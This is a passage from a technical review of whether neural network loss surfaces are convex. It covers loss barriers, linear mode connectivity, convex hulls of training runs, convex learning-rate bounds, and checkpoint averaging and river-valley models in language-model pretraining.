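| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | (none trained well enough) | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 83% | (none trained well enough) | 100% |

Some of these cells contain only four networks, but the pattern also appeared in residual networks on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, 54% of those trained with SGD and 77% of those trained with Adam failed. All of these networks trained without much difficulty, so a bump on the straight line evidently did not hinder training.

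Lucas and colleagues also found that networks whose weights had moved farther were more likely to fail, and suggested that distance encourages failure. *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) gives a counterexample. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at constant learning rates, the loss along the line fell steadily at rates of 0.1 and 0.001 but not at 0.01, although the weights move farthest at 0.1.

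The penalty on large weights also affected the loss along the line. Without a penalty, some runs had barriers and others did not. With a coefficient of 0.0001 the loss always fell steadily, and with 0.0005, which gave the best test accuracy, it had a plateau followed by a sudden drop. The data can also change the result, even with the same network and optimiser. The loss of a small fully connected network fell steadily on MNIST, but on a dataset of points arranged in spirals it rose above its initial value. Vlaar and Frankle conclude that the shape of the loss along the line does not reliably predict test accuracy, and they advise caution in drawing broader conclusions from it.

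### Loss barriers and runs with a shared start

For two weight vectors A and B, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all shares α between 0 and 1, of

L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B).

At α = ½, this expression is the Jensen gap with its sign reversed, so if the Jensen gap is −0.3, the barrier is at least 0.3. When the gap is positive, there can still be a barrier elsewhere on the line, but the two measurements usually agree because barriers are typically highest at the midpoint.

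If there is no barrier, the loss stays on or below the chord from A to B. Convexity also requires the loss to stay on or below every shorter chord on the same line.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how early the outcome of a training run is settled. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends, and treated anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier. That threshold is larger than the average gap of 1.2 points that Athiwaratkun and colleagues took as evidence of convexity.

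When they copied the larger networks at the very start of training, the error on the straight line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. Only a small digit classifier had no such barrier. When they made the copies later, the barrier shrank and then disappeared. The CIFAR-10 results were the same when each copy trained for the full number of steps, so the barrier did not disappear because later copies had less time to drift apart.

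Frankle's 2020 paper contains a companion measurement. He also drew lines from intermediate checkpoints to the final weights of the same run. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 a barrier appeared as early as step 16 of about 62,500, and for ResNet-50 at about step 256 of 112,590. These barriers vanished again later in training:

| Network and data | Two copies end up without a barrier if they split at or after | No barrier between a checkpoint and its own run's final weights after |
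|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 2,000 (3%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5%) | step 8,000 (13%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | step 50,000 (44%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | (not measured) |

These figures are for test data. On training error, the barrier between copies of ResNet-50 disappeared at a later split, and the barrier for Inception-v3 did not disappear at any split Frankle and colleagues tried.

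VGG-16 and ResNet-50 do not fit well with the explanation that SGD enters a convex basin and stays there. Two copies of VGG-16 that split at step 1,000 finish without a barrier between them, but for thousands of steps after the split, a barrier still separates the run from its own final weights. No convex region can contain both ends of a line with a barrier on it, so the run's destination seems to be settled well before the run enters any convex region around that destination. The second column is more relevant to the late part of the path, where the absence of barriers is necessary for convexity but not sufficient.

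### The convex hull of many runs

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points it is a triangle, and for four it is usually a tetrahedron. In *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022) extended the experiment with two copies to many copies and looked at the loss inside their hull:

1. Train one network for k epochs, make P copies, and train each to the end with its own data order.
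2. Draw random shares that add up to 1, with all sets of shares equally likely, and average the P final weight vectors with these shares.
3. Find the final weight vector nearest to this average, and check whether the average has a lower training loss.
4. As a control, start from the same nearest endpoint, move the same distance in a random direction, and check that point's loss as well.

They did this for ResNet-20 and for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, both on CIFAR-10. They trained LeNet-5 with and without momentum. The fourth case was SIREN, a network with sine functions in place of ReLUs, which they trained to reproduce a recording of Bach.

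If the copies split after a short initial phase, the probability that a point in the hull had a lower loss than its nearest endpoint quickly approached 1. The control's random steps almost always increased the loss. The split could come long before the training loss had converged, and often before it had halved. The distance between endpoints was of the same order as the distance from the initial weights to the split and from the split to the end, so the hulls were not tiny.

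P points can span at most P − 1 dimensions, and the hulls reached that maximum. For LeNet-5, with over 300 endpoints, the hull's extent did not appear to drop to zero before that limit, and it showed no abrupt change at ten dimensions, the number of classes. The hull is therefore not confined to the roughly ten steepest Hessian directions. The low loss between the endpoints is more interesting than the hull's high dimension, because independent noise in a space with far more dimensions would also spread 300 endpoints in 299 directions.

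The experiment tests less of the hull than its dimension suggests, because samples from a hull with many endpoints cluster around the endpoints' average, which is the hull's centre. If all sets of shares are equally likely, the root-mean-square distance from the centre is 1/√(P + 1) times as large for sampled points as for the P endpoints. This ratio is 41% for five endpoints and under 6% for 300, so in a large hull the regions near the edges and corners go almost untested.

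Yunis and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, so noise kept every endpoint above the bottom of the basin. A convex bowl would therefore have a lower loss near the centre, but so would many surfaces that are bowl-shaped only on a large scale.

### Two measurements that did not change

If training enters a convex region early on, simpler measures of convexity ought to change at that moment. Yunis and colleagues tried two.

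The first was the ratio of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue to the largest along the training path. It was almost always negative and usually small. In their plots it goes no lower than about −0.005 for SIREN and −0.04 for ResNet-20, but for LeNet-5 without momentum the plot's axis extends to −0.6, which is not small. The ratio also does not show how many eigenvalues are negative.

The second was a Jensen test over very short distances. They computed two possible SGD steps from the current weights, using different mini-batches, and compared the training loss halfway between the two resulting points with the mean loss at those points. The gap was positive in nearly every case throughout training.

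This is a lenient test. For plain SGD, the two points differ by η(g₁ − g₂), where η is the learning rate and g₁ and g₂ are the two mini-batch gradients. If C is the covariance of the gradient noise and H the Hessian, the quadratic formula gives a mean gap of

¼η² tr(HC).

As with pairs of checkpoints, the directions of strong upward curvature tend to dominate this sum and can hide downward curvature in the others.

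Neither measure changed noticeably at the point in training after which splits produce a hull of low loss. Yunis and colleagues suggest that they may have sampled the measures too sparsely to catch a change, or that training may be much more convex throughout than researchers expect. A summary on Yunis's website more bluntly describes optimisation as "not convex anywhere along the trajectory", and the negative eigenvalues support this description.

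The endpoints of a hull also make different mistakes. For both versions of LeNet-5, the share of training images that all endpoints classified correctly was well below the accuracy of a single endpoint. Points inside the hull were more accurate than the endpoints, which resembles the gain from an ensemble, so part of the low loss there may come from averaging different predictions. ResNet-20 fitted nearly all its training images, so its endpoints had little disagreement to average out.

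### Downward curvature inside a hull

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) defines an ε-convex basin as a convex set in which the loss violates Jensen's inequality by at most ε for any weighted average of points. The paper points out that meeting this bound on the line between every pair of endpoints is necessary, but not sufficient, for their convex hull to be such a basin. For example, suppose each point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with weights a, b and c, and the loss there is 27abc. The loss is zero along all three sides, where one weight is always zero, but rises to 1 at the centre.

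Sampling the interior, as Yunis and colleagues did, would find that bump but can miss others. Suppose the loss is (r² − 1)², where r is the distance from some centre, and the endpoints are spread evenly around the centre at r = 2, where the loss is 9. Every other point in the hull has a smaller r and a lower loss, so every weighted average of the endpoints passes the test. Yet the centre is a local maximum, with a loss of 1 and a curvature of −4 in every direction, surrounded by a circular valley with zero loss.

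Detecting this would require testing new pairs of points that lie inside the hull, as in the proof by repeated halving, or computing the curvature within the hull directly. A hull with five corners has four dimensions, so four Hessian-vector products at an interior point are enough to give the curvature in every direction within the hull. The eigenvalues that Yunis and colleagues reported come from the training path and cover all directions, most of which lead out of the hull. The loss could therefore be convex within the hull even though the Hessian at its corners has negative eigenvalues.

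### An explanation from singular vectors

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reprints the hull experiments and proposes a cause. The singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with a size (the singular value) and a pair of directions (the singular vectors). Yunis found that the largest pieces grow fastest and that their directions settle well before the end of training. If a run splits after that, its copies share the largest pieces and differ mainly in the small ones.

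Averaging two checkpoints leaves a shared piece of size 10 unchanged, but shrinks two pieces of size 1 in unrelated directions to ½ each. Shrinking the small pieces should not do much harm, because removing the smaller half of the pieces from nearly every matrix barely affected the networks in the thesis.

Copies without a barrier between them shared their top singular vectors in all four models tested: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. Copies from different initial runs had barriers and did not share these vectors, even when they split at the same time and saw the data in the same order. Yunis also added random changes to the weights during training. As these changes got larger, the barriers grew and the agreement between top singular vectors disappeared.

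This does not establish that the shared vectors cause the connection, because a large enough random change could send two copies into different valleys and alter their singular vectors as a side effect. Yunis says the thesis does not fully answer the question. If the explanation is right, though, low loss between endpoints requires only that they share the parts of the weights that matter most, even if the surface is not convex.

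### Independently trained networks

Networks with different initial weights normally have a high barrier between them. Some of it comes from the arbitrary order of the hidden units. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari et al. (2022) conjecture that this is the only cause, so that correctly reordering the units of one network will probably remove the barrier between two SGD solutions.

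Sharma and colleagues separate two versions of this claim. The weak version allows a different reordering for each pair of networks, while the strong version requires a single reordering of each network that removes the barriers between all pairs. They argue that only the strong version would make the loss surface convex after reordering. But even the strong version doesn't guarantee convexity, since the triangle above has no barrier between any two of its corners and is still not convex. Experiments support the weak version for sufficiently wide networks, but there is very little evidence for the strong one. Sharma and colleagues found that aligning two networks to a third, unrelated network lowers the barrier between the first two, and that this works better in wider networks.

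Reordering has not removed the barriers between the narrower, standard ResNets. The conjecture could still hold, because finding the best order is computationally hard and current algorithms only approximate it.

Other researchers have proposed a weaker conjecture that could also hold for narrower networks. They suggest that, after reordering, the solutions form a star domain, a set with at least one special point that can be joined to every other point by a straight line inside the set. The minimisers of a²b², the function from the previous section, are an example. They form a cross, and straight lines within it connect the origin to every other point, but the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the cross. If real solutions form a star domain, averaging any solution with the special one would give another solution, but averaging two arbitrary solutions might not.

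## Convex theory and checkpoint averaging in large models

Convex theory predicts how the loss responds to the learning rate. It also predicts that averaging checkpoints works about as well as lowering the learning rate at the end of training. Both predictions hold well in language models, even though their Hessians have negative eigenvalues. These results don't show that the loss surface is nearly convex, because the inequalities behind the first prediction involve only points on the training path, and averaging can also work on non-convex surfaces.

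### A convex bound with the shape of a loss curve

Developers of language models usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. The cosine schedule lowers it from its peak along half a cosine wave. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises the rate over a short warmup, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it in a final "cooldown", during which the loss drops suddenly.

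Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found the same drop in a bound for SGD on convex functions. Aaron Defazio and colleagues had proved the bound in 2023 for the last weights of a run rather than for an average. Write ηₜ for the learning rate at step t and Sₜ for the sum of the rates from step t to the last step, T. With some algebra from Bu and colleagues, the bound on the expected final loss becomes

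L\* + D²/(2S₁) + (G²/2) · [η_T + Σ ηₜ²/Sₜ₊₁],

where the sum runs over all steps before the last. As in the opening section, L\* is the minimum loss, D is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser and G² limits the mean squared length of the gradients.

The bound divides the noise term of each step by the sum of the rates that follow, because later steps can undo earlier noise. At a constant rate, the last steps have little training after them, and the bracket grows with the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes this growth by making the late steps small. With the best peak rate for each schedule, the bound on the excess loss is a multiple of DG/√T. For 100,000 steps, the formulas give:

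| Schedule | Bound, in units of DG/√T | Best peak rate, in units of D/(G√T) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.62 | 0.28 |
| WSD with 20% cooldown | 2.16 | 0.51 |
| Cosine | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Linear decay | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Cosine and WSD should therefore end at similar losses, with cosine needing about twice the peak learning rate. Schaipp and colleagues found both to be true of the Llama-style model with 210 million weights whose loss curves they compared with the bound. The sudden drop in loss is not a sign of non-convexity, because it also appears in a worst-case lower bound and when gradient descent minimises a simple, kinked convex function of two variables.

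Schaipp and colleagues also used the theory to set learning rates for new runs. To extend a WSD run from 50,000 steps, they multiplied the constant rate by 0.525 for 100,000 steps and by 0.375 for 200,000. On models with 124 and 210 million weights, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. They estimate that matching that gain with the old rate would take 6% to 7% more training. The theory also predicts that the best peak rate roughly doubles when linear decay replaces a 20% cooldown. A sweep over learning rates on the smaller model matched this almost perfectly, and the final loss fell from 2.9660 to 2.9535.

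### Fitting the bound

Bu and colleagues fitted the bound to loss curves instead of only comparing shapes. Their derivation also shows where Jensen's inequality enters. The argument from the opening section, repeated with changing learning rates, gives

Σ ηₜ(Lₜ − L\*) / Σ ηₜ ≤ D²/(2 Σ ηₜ) + G² Σ ηₜ²/(2 Σ ηₜ),

where Lₜ is the expected loss at step t. The left side is a weighted mean of the excess losses along the path. As in the opening section, Jensen's inequality comes in only afterwards, in the step from this mean to the loss of the averaged weights.

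The bound for the last weights compares each point of the path with later points, using the fact that a convex function lies above its tangent planes, and does not use Jensen's inequality. Bu and colleagues used this bound for their fits because the bound for averaged weights describes loss curves less precisely. A good fit therefore does not test Jensen's inequality, although both the bound and the inequality hold on a convex surface.

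They replaced L\*, D and G with three constants, fitted these to half of a run's steps and predicted the loss for the rest. The runs included ResNet-18 on ImageNet and GPT-2 on web text, each with two optimisers and four schedules. In one schedule the learning rate rose and fell five times, and the loss of ResNet-18 oscillated with it as predicted. After a short initial period, the predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95).

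The theory gives a simpler law for the final loss. If the peak learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the final loss should be about L∞ + Q/√T, where L∞ and Q are fitted constants. In GPT-2 runs of 100 to 500,000 steps, this law held from about 2,500 steps onwards and extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer. Bu and colleagues also report extrapolating across a 70-fold increase in model size, from 0.1 to 7 billion weights. But L∞ and Q depend on model size, so the small model provides the form of the law and the best scaled learning rate for the larger one, but not its loss.

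The law describes training loss. When a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 820 epochs, the test loss stopped following the law once the network overfitted, while the training loss still followed it.

### What the fits say about convexity

Bu and colleagues write that they "renounce the physical meaning" of the fitted constants. The proof doesn't cover optimisers such as AdamW even on convex functions, and D and G are hard to derive for a real network. Fitted constants can also hide a failure of convexity. If the inequalities in the proof held only with their right sides multiplied by 10, both error terms in the bound would be 10 times larger, but the fitted values of D² and G² would increase to match and the predicted curve would keep its shape.

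A high R² doesn't establish the 1/√T law either. If the excess loss fell as T^−0.37 and someone measured it at six run lengths, each twice the last, a straight line in 1/√T would still fit the six points with an R² of 0.996. Bu and colleagues fit the 1/√T law to the final losses of the Chinchilla language models with an R² of at least 0.978, but Schaipp and colleagues use a different law for the same family of models, with a training-length exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.5.

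Even if the constants kept their meaning, the proof would need its inequalities to hold only along the path. On the saddle x² − y² from the opening section, a run that starts on the line y = 0, with noise only in the x direction, satisfies every inequality in the proof relative to the lowest point on that line, even though the surface bends downward in the y direction everywhere. For GPT-2, the path inequality is also in doubt. In 2024, Tran and colleagues found it violated on balance towards the final weights of another run, but their 2025 revision describes the ratio as typically positive.

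Some successful predictions contain no fitted constants, which is the best reply to the objection about curve fitting. D and G cancel when one compares the best learning rates of two schedules, so the factor of two between cosine and WSD comes from the theory alone, as does the factor for switching to linear decay. Fitting a curve with three free constants would not produce these numbers in advance. They are good evidence that the loss along the path responds to the learning rate much as it would on a convex surface, but they don't establish the shape of the surface around the path. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for the match, and Bu and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations.

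### Averaging instead of lowering the learning rate

At a constant learning rate, the convex guarantee is DG/√T for the averaged weights and 3.62 times that for the last weights of a 100,000-step run. Schaipp and colleagues cite a sharper proof that gives the last weights under linear decay the same DG/√T guarantee. No method can do better on the worst convex function with bounded gradients, so averaging and linear decay are equally good in convex theory.

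Simple algebra also links them. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the changes in the weights between four successive checkpoints. The average of the four is

w₁ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃,

which is what one would get by replaying the run with steadily smaller steps. The replay differs from real decay because its gradients come from the constant-rate path. *WSM* (2025) develops this connection into a recipe for converting decay schedules into sets of averaging weights.

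Developers now average pretraining checkpoints of large models, which amounts to a Jensen test. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, measured the validation loss between checkpoints of GPT-2. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance, covers mixture-of-experts models with up to 200 billion weights, only some of which are used for each token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe averages that became the final base models, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a trial of averaging after the learning rate had decayed.

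| Source | Checkpoints in the average | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 2, 500 steps apart | Both members | Clearly lower loss than either |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 6, about 1.6 billion tokens apart | Every member | Better than any of them |
| *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* | Usually 10; best spacing 4 to 80 billion tokens, depending on model size | The model before averaging | Programming score up from 31.1 to 36.6 (13 billion weights) and from 54.3 to 61.6 (100 billion) |
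| *Nemotron 3 Super* | A sliding window, the best of three lengths | The current checkpoint | Better at a constant rate, with a smaller lead during decay |
| *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* | 2 or more from the end of the run, about 4,000 steps apart | Single checkpoints | Small gains in German at most |

Most of these sources report benchmark scores instead of loss, and none gives the mean score of the checkpoints that were averaged. An averaged model that beats its best checkpoint must also beat the checkpoints' mean score, so the results in the first two rows imply positive gaps. If the averaged model beats only the newest checkpoint, the gap is still positive as long as the older checkpoints are on average no better than the newest, which is likely while a model is still improving. Choosing the best of three averaging windows also favours the averaged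 model.

To compare averaging with decay, the ByteDance team split the training run of a model with 13 billion weights after 1.4 trillion tokens. They trained one copy at a constant learning rate and the other at a decaying rate, for 250 billion tokens each. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints performed much better than the copy with the decaying rate at first and about as well later, as one would expect from the convex guarantees.

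Convexity gives no such guarantee for merging methods that do not take a weighted average, such as TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts between their signs. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), even the best TIES configuration did worse than the final unmerged checkpoint.

### When averaging fails

Averaging checkpoints can hurt performance early in training. At 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unmerged model. Ten checkpoints spaced 16 billion tokens apart include one from the 60-billion-token mark, when the model was much worse.

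This failure does not necessarily mean a negative Jensen gap, since an averaged model can perform better than the mean of its checkpoints and still be worse than the newest one. If the run is still descending a convex slope, averaging places the weights behind their current position. By the end of training, the ByteDance averages improved with more checkpoints, and an average of 15 checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than an average of three.

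Averaging also helps little after the learning rate has decayed. In the runs of Zhou and colleagues, the loss of the averaged weights gradually approached that of the unaveraged weights as the learning rate fell. The gap between the two losses also shrinks with the learning rate in a quadratic bowl, whose curvature is constant, so its shrinking is not evidence that the surface has become less convex.

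*Trajectory Soup* tested averages over a wider region. It trained several copies, or branches, of a language model with 7.9 billion weights for 600 billion tokens each, varying the data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser between branches. It saved checkpoints every 25 billion tokens, averaged the ones with the lowest validation loss within each branch, and then averaged the branches. The best point on the line between two branch averages had a lower validation loss than either average.

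The gains on benchmarks were small. The best average within one branch scored 68.55. Averaging across branches gave 68.72 for the same total training and 68.96 when every branch ran to its full length. The best score rose from 68.79 with two branches to 69.08 with five. But adding checkpoints to the average beyond about 16 gave no reliable gain and often lowered the score.

*Trajectory Soup* also reports how much the merged model of each pair of branches outscores the mean of its two members, which is a Jensen gap in benchmark scores. Pairs that had moved in similar directions gained less, with a correlation of −0.80 between the cosine of their directions and the gain. A bowl with roughly constant curvature would show this pattern, because two branches that have each moved a distance r, in directions with cosine c, are separated by a squared distance of 2r²(1 − c), so the gap should shrink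 as c approaches 1.

However, the team included only branches whose training loss stayed within 1% of the baseline's, so these branches were not a random sample of the loss surface. The team also warns that more aggressive changes can make the merged model worse than the individual models it combines.

### The river-valley picture

In 2024, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proposed another explanation for the sudden drop in loss during cooldown. They compare the loss surface to a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls while drifting downstream. The bouncing keeps the loss high and hides the progress along the floor. A cooldown lets the weights sink to the floor, and averaging them has a similar effect because it cancels the bouncing.

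Zhou and colleagues write the model as

L ≈ ℓ(s) + ½zᵀHz,

where s is the position along the river, ℓ(s) is the height of the floor and z is the displacement from the floor. All curvatures across the valley are positive. They prove that averaging N checkpoints divides the mean squared distance from the floor by about N if the checkpoints are far enough apart in training for their noise to be nearly independent.

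In this model, two checkpoints on opposite walls have a large positive gap. Two checkpoints on the floor have a gap that depends only on ℓ and is zero if the floor slopes evenly. If the floor bends sideways, as in the valley ab = 1, the straight line between two of its points climbs a wall, so the gap can be negative.

To estimate the effect of such a bend, suppose the floor curves like a circle of radius R and two checkpoints lie a distance d apart along it. Their midpoint is about d²/(8R) away from the floor. If the wall has curvature λ, this offset adds λd⁴/(128R²) to the loss. If the checkpoints also have independent noise of variance σ² in that direction, averaging them removes λσ²/4. The gap is therefore positive only if d is below about 2.4√(Rσ), regardless of λ. With R = 100 and σ = 1, the limit is about 24. A curved floor would make averaging fail for checkpoints that are far apart,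 even late in training.

### Separating a river valley from a convex surface

If a valley is straight and its floor has no downward curvature, the valley model of the loss is convex because it is the sum of two convex functions, one for the floor and one for the walls. Positive Jensen gaps between checkpoints that bounce between the walls therefore cannot distinguish the valley model from a convex one. The drop in loss during cooldown cannot distinguish them either, because Schaipp and colleagues reproduced it on a convex function.

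Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2's loss was U-shaped between raw checkpoints 500 steps apart but fell steadily between successive averages of eight checkpoints. They interpret the steady fall as movement along the valley floor. But successive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, so each average differs from the last by only an eighth of the difference between the checkpoint that enters and the one that leaves. Noise across the valley therefore contributes about 64 times less to the Jensen gap than it does for two raw checkpoints, and an ordinary convex bowl with a gentle slope would show the same change from a U shape to a steady fall.

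They also report that, in models with up to 2 billion weights, more than 94% of the variance among five successive averages lay along a single direction. Smoothing alone can produce such a straight path, although they argue that it would not. For a random walk in a high-dimensional space with no valley, five successive averages of eight points have about 96% of their variance along one direction, because neighbouring steps overlap so much.

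Moving the weights past the newest average along the same direction gives better evidence for a sloping floor. This lowered the validation loss further in every model family the researchers trained. It also raised the mean benchmark score of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model from 57.07 to 57.47. However, they used that score to choose how far to move, which favours the method. A floor that keeps sloping down is still compatible with convexity.

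Meterez and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both found negative Hessian eigenvalues throughout the training of language models, which is evidence against plain convexity. When Meterez and colleagues substituted a convex quadratic for the loss, it tracked training at a constant learning rate with averaging very poorly. Neither result shows that the negative curvature comes from a bend in a valley floor.

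In *Trajectory Soup*, the loss on the line between two averaged branches dipped below the loss at both ends. This is hard to explain with the simplest river-valley model, which has only one flat direction. If averaging had brought both branches down to the same straight river, the loss between them would follow the height of the valley floor and would normally fall steadily from one to the other. If the river bent sharply, the line between them would climb a wall. Either averaging within each branch left some of the wall noise in place, or the valley floor is wide, with several slow directions in which the surface still curves upward.
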